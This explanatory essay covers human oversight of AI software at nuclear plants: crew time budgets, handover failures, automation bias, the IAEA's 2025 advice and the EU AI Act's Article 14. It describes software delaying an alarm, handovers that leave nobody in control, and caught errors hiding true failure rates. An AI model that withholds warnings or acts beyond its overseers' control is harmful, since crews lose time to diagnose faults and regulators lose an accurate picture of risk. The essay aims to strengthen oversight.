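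Suppose a leak would damage the fuel 45 minutes after it starts. The crew needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 3 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, which leaves 30 for diagnosis. By Swain and Guttmann's rough estimates, the chance that the crew would fail to diagnose the fault within 30 minutes is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that software spends the first 20 minutes trying to fix the leak before it sounds the alarm. The crew then has only 10 minutes for diagnosis, and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 10.

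The time budget should therefore start when the crew receives a clear warning, not when the software detects a problem. The same calculation applies to remote operation. If a storm disturbed two distant reactors at once, an operator who spent 20 minutes on one would have 20 fewer minutes for the other.

If operators cannot complete the steps in the time available, the licensee should automate the action or change the plant. A larger water tank, for example, might give operators two hours to act instead of 10 minutes. Passive safety features often replace human judgement, but they can also give people enough time to use it.

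### Handing over control

Taking over from a machine uses part of the time budget and can itself fail. Mascherona and colleagues used a standard method of hazard analysis to list some of these failures. The software might request a takeover only when the process has reached a critical phase. It might stop monitoring for trouble before the person has finished taking over, so that briefly neither is in control. The person might take over without understanding the state of the plant, or hand control back while signs remain that the software cannot handle the situation. The causes they identify include failed sensors, gaps in training data, and too much or too little trust in the automation.

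Gaube and colleagues consider handover the least demanding form of oversight. Detecting errors in a system that seems to be working is harder, in their view, and it is harder still for a person and an AI system to do better together than either would alone. This order makes sense if the person has plenty of warning. But a sudden handover at a reactor could be the hardest of the three, because the crew has to learn what is happening while controlling it.

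A safer arrangement would keep the software in control, or bring the plant to a safe state, until a supervisor confirms that she has taken over. The display would always show who or what was in control. If nobody confirmed within a set time, the plant would move to a safe state automatically. The system would also record when the supervisor confirmed, which would help investigators work out which decisions she could have made.

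A record that a supervisor confirmed an automated decision should not settle who was at fault. A worried supervisor may press the confirm button before she understands the problem, and the licensee could then use her confirmation to shift the blame onto her. Investigators would still have to find out what her screens showed and how many minutes she had left to act.

### The IAEA's advice

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in September 2025. The publication represents expert opinion, not a consensus of the agency's member states, and does not bind licensees.

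The agency says operators should have enough training to judge whether the AI is working properly, and should know what to monitor, when to step in and what to do then. It also says licensees should define the operator's role and consider the operator's performance when they evaluate the AI. It adds that a backstop who accepts every recommendation "is not serving their function". Planting errors in simulator training could reveal this habit.

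The section on human factors does not set a minimum response time, so a plant could give its staff excellent training but too little time to use it. The section also does not discuss whether operators have the motivation and freedom to object.

The IAEA also describes a gradual route to autonomy. Software would first make recommendations while the plant ran as usual. If it did well, it would take on more work under supervision and might eventually run unsupervised. The licensee should document this plan and specify how it will measure performance at each stage.

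Running the software alongside normal operation is a good way to find its errors before they can do harm. The later stages are harder to judge because operators who catch the software's errors can make it look safer than it is. If a program makes ten serious errors during a trial and its operators catch eight, the plant will report only two harmful events, but it should expect ten without the operators. A licensee therefore needs to count the errors that people caught as well as those that caused damage.

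### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of the same requirements into law for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the text as amended to July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for faults;
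- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues, writing shortly before the Act became law, found that it covers power and knowledge well. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues found little about the overseer's intentions, and pointed out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. This could matter at a plant where a drifting sensor sends software false readings.

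The words "safe state" are valuable because they prevent a provider from meeting the duty with a button that just cuts the power. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override, which supports the role of setting limits beforehand. The clause on automation bias may achieve less, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students beforehand only partly helped.

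Article 14 also doesn't specify how much time a human overseer must have. Whether ten seconds is enough for effective oversight, for example, has to be decided case by case, and a court could rule that it is not.

### Which plant systems the Act covers

An ordinary reactor trip is not an AI system under the Act, because it only follows rules that people wrote. For systems that do count, the relevant category is safety components used in running critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A nuclear power plant seems to fit this category, but the European Commission's draft examples include electricity grids and heating plants, not nuclear plants. The Commission says its draft guidelines are not exhaustive.

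In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed what counts as a safety component in the EU. Under its preamble, the provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to assist users, improve performance or provide automation do not qualify. A machine-learning program that an operator installs to keep a reactor within its safety limits would probably be covered. A program that its supplier sells only for smoothing the reactor's output might not be, although it could move the same equipment.

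According to the draft examples, a program that warns grid controllers of a possible outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to their options and the grid can operate safely without it. By that reasoning, software that recommends actions to a reactor crew could fall outside Article 14. Yet people often follow bad advice, so crews using such software may particularly need help overseeing it. The draft deals separately with software that supports decisions about grid shutdowns, so reactor software might be classified differently.

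The Act also covers some AI through product law, but the 2026 regulation moved machinery towards separate rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. An AI-controlled crane inside a plant would therefore fall mainly under machinery law.

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026, but the same regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Until the duties apply, a European licensee that installs AI has to rely on its nuclear regulator's requirements to decide how much authority, information and time its operators need.
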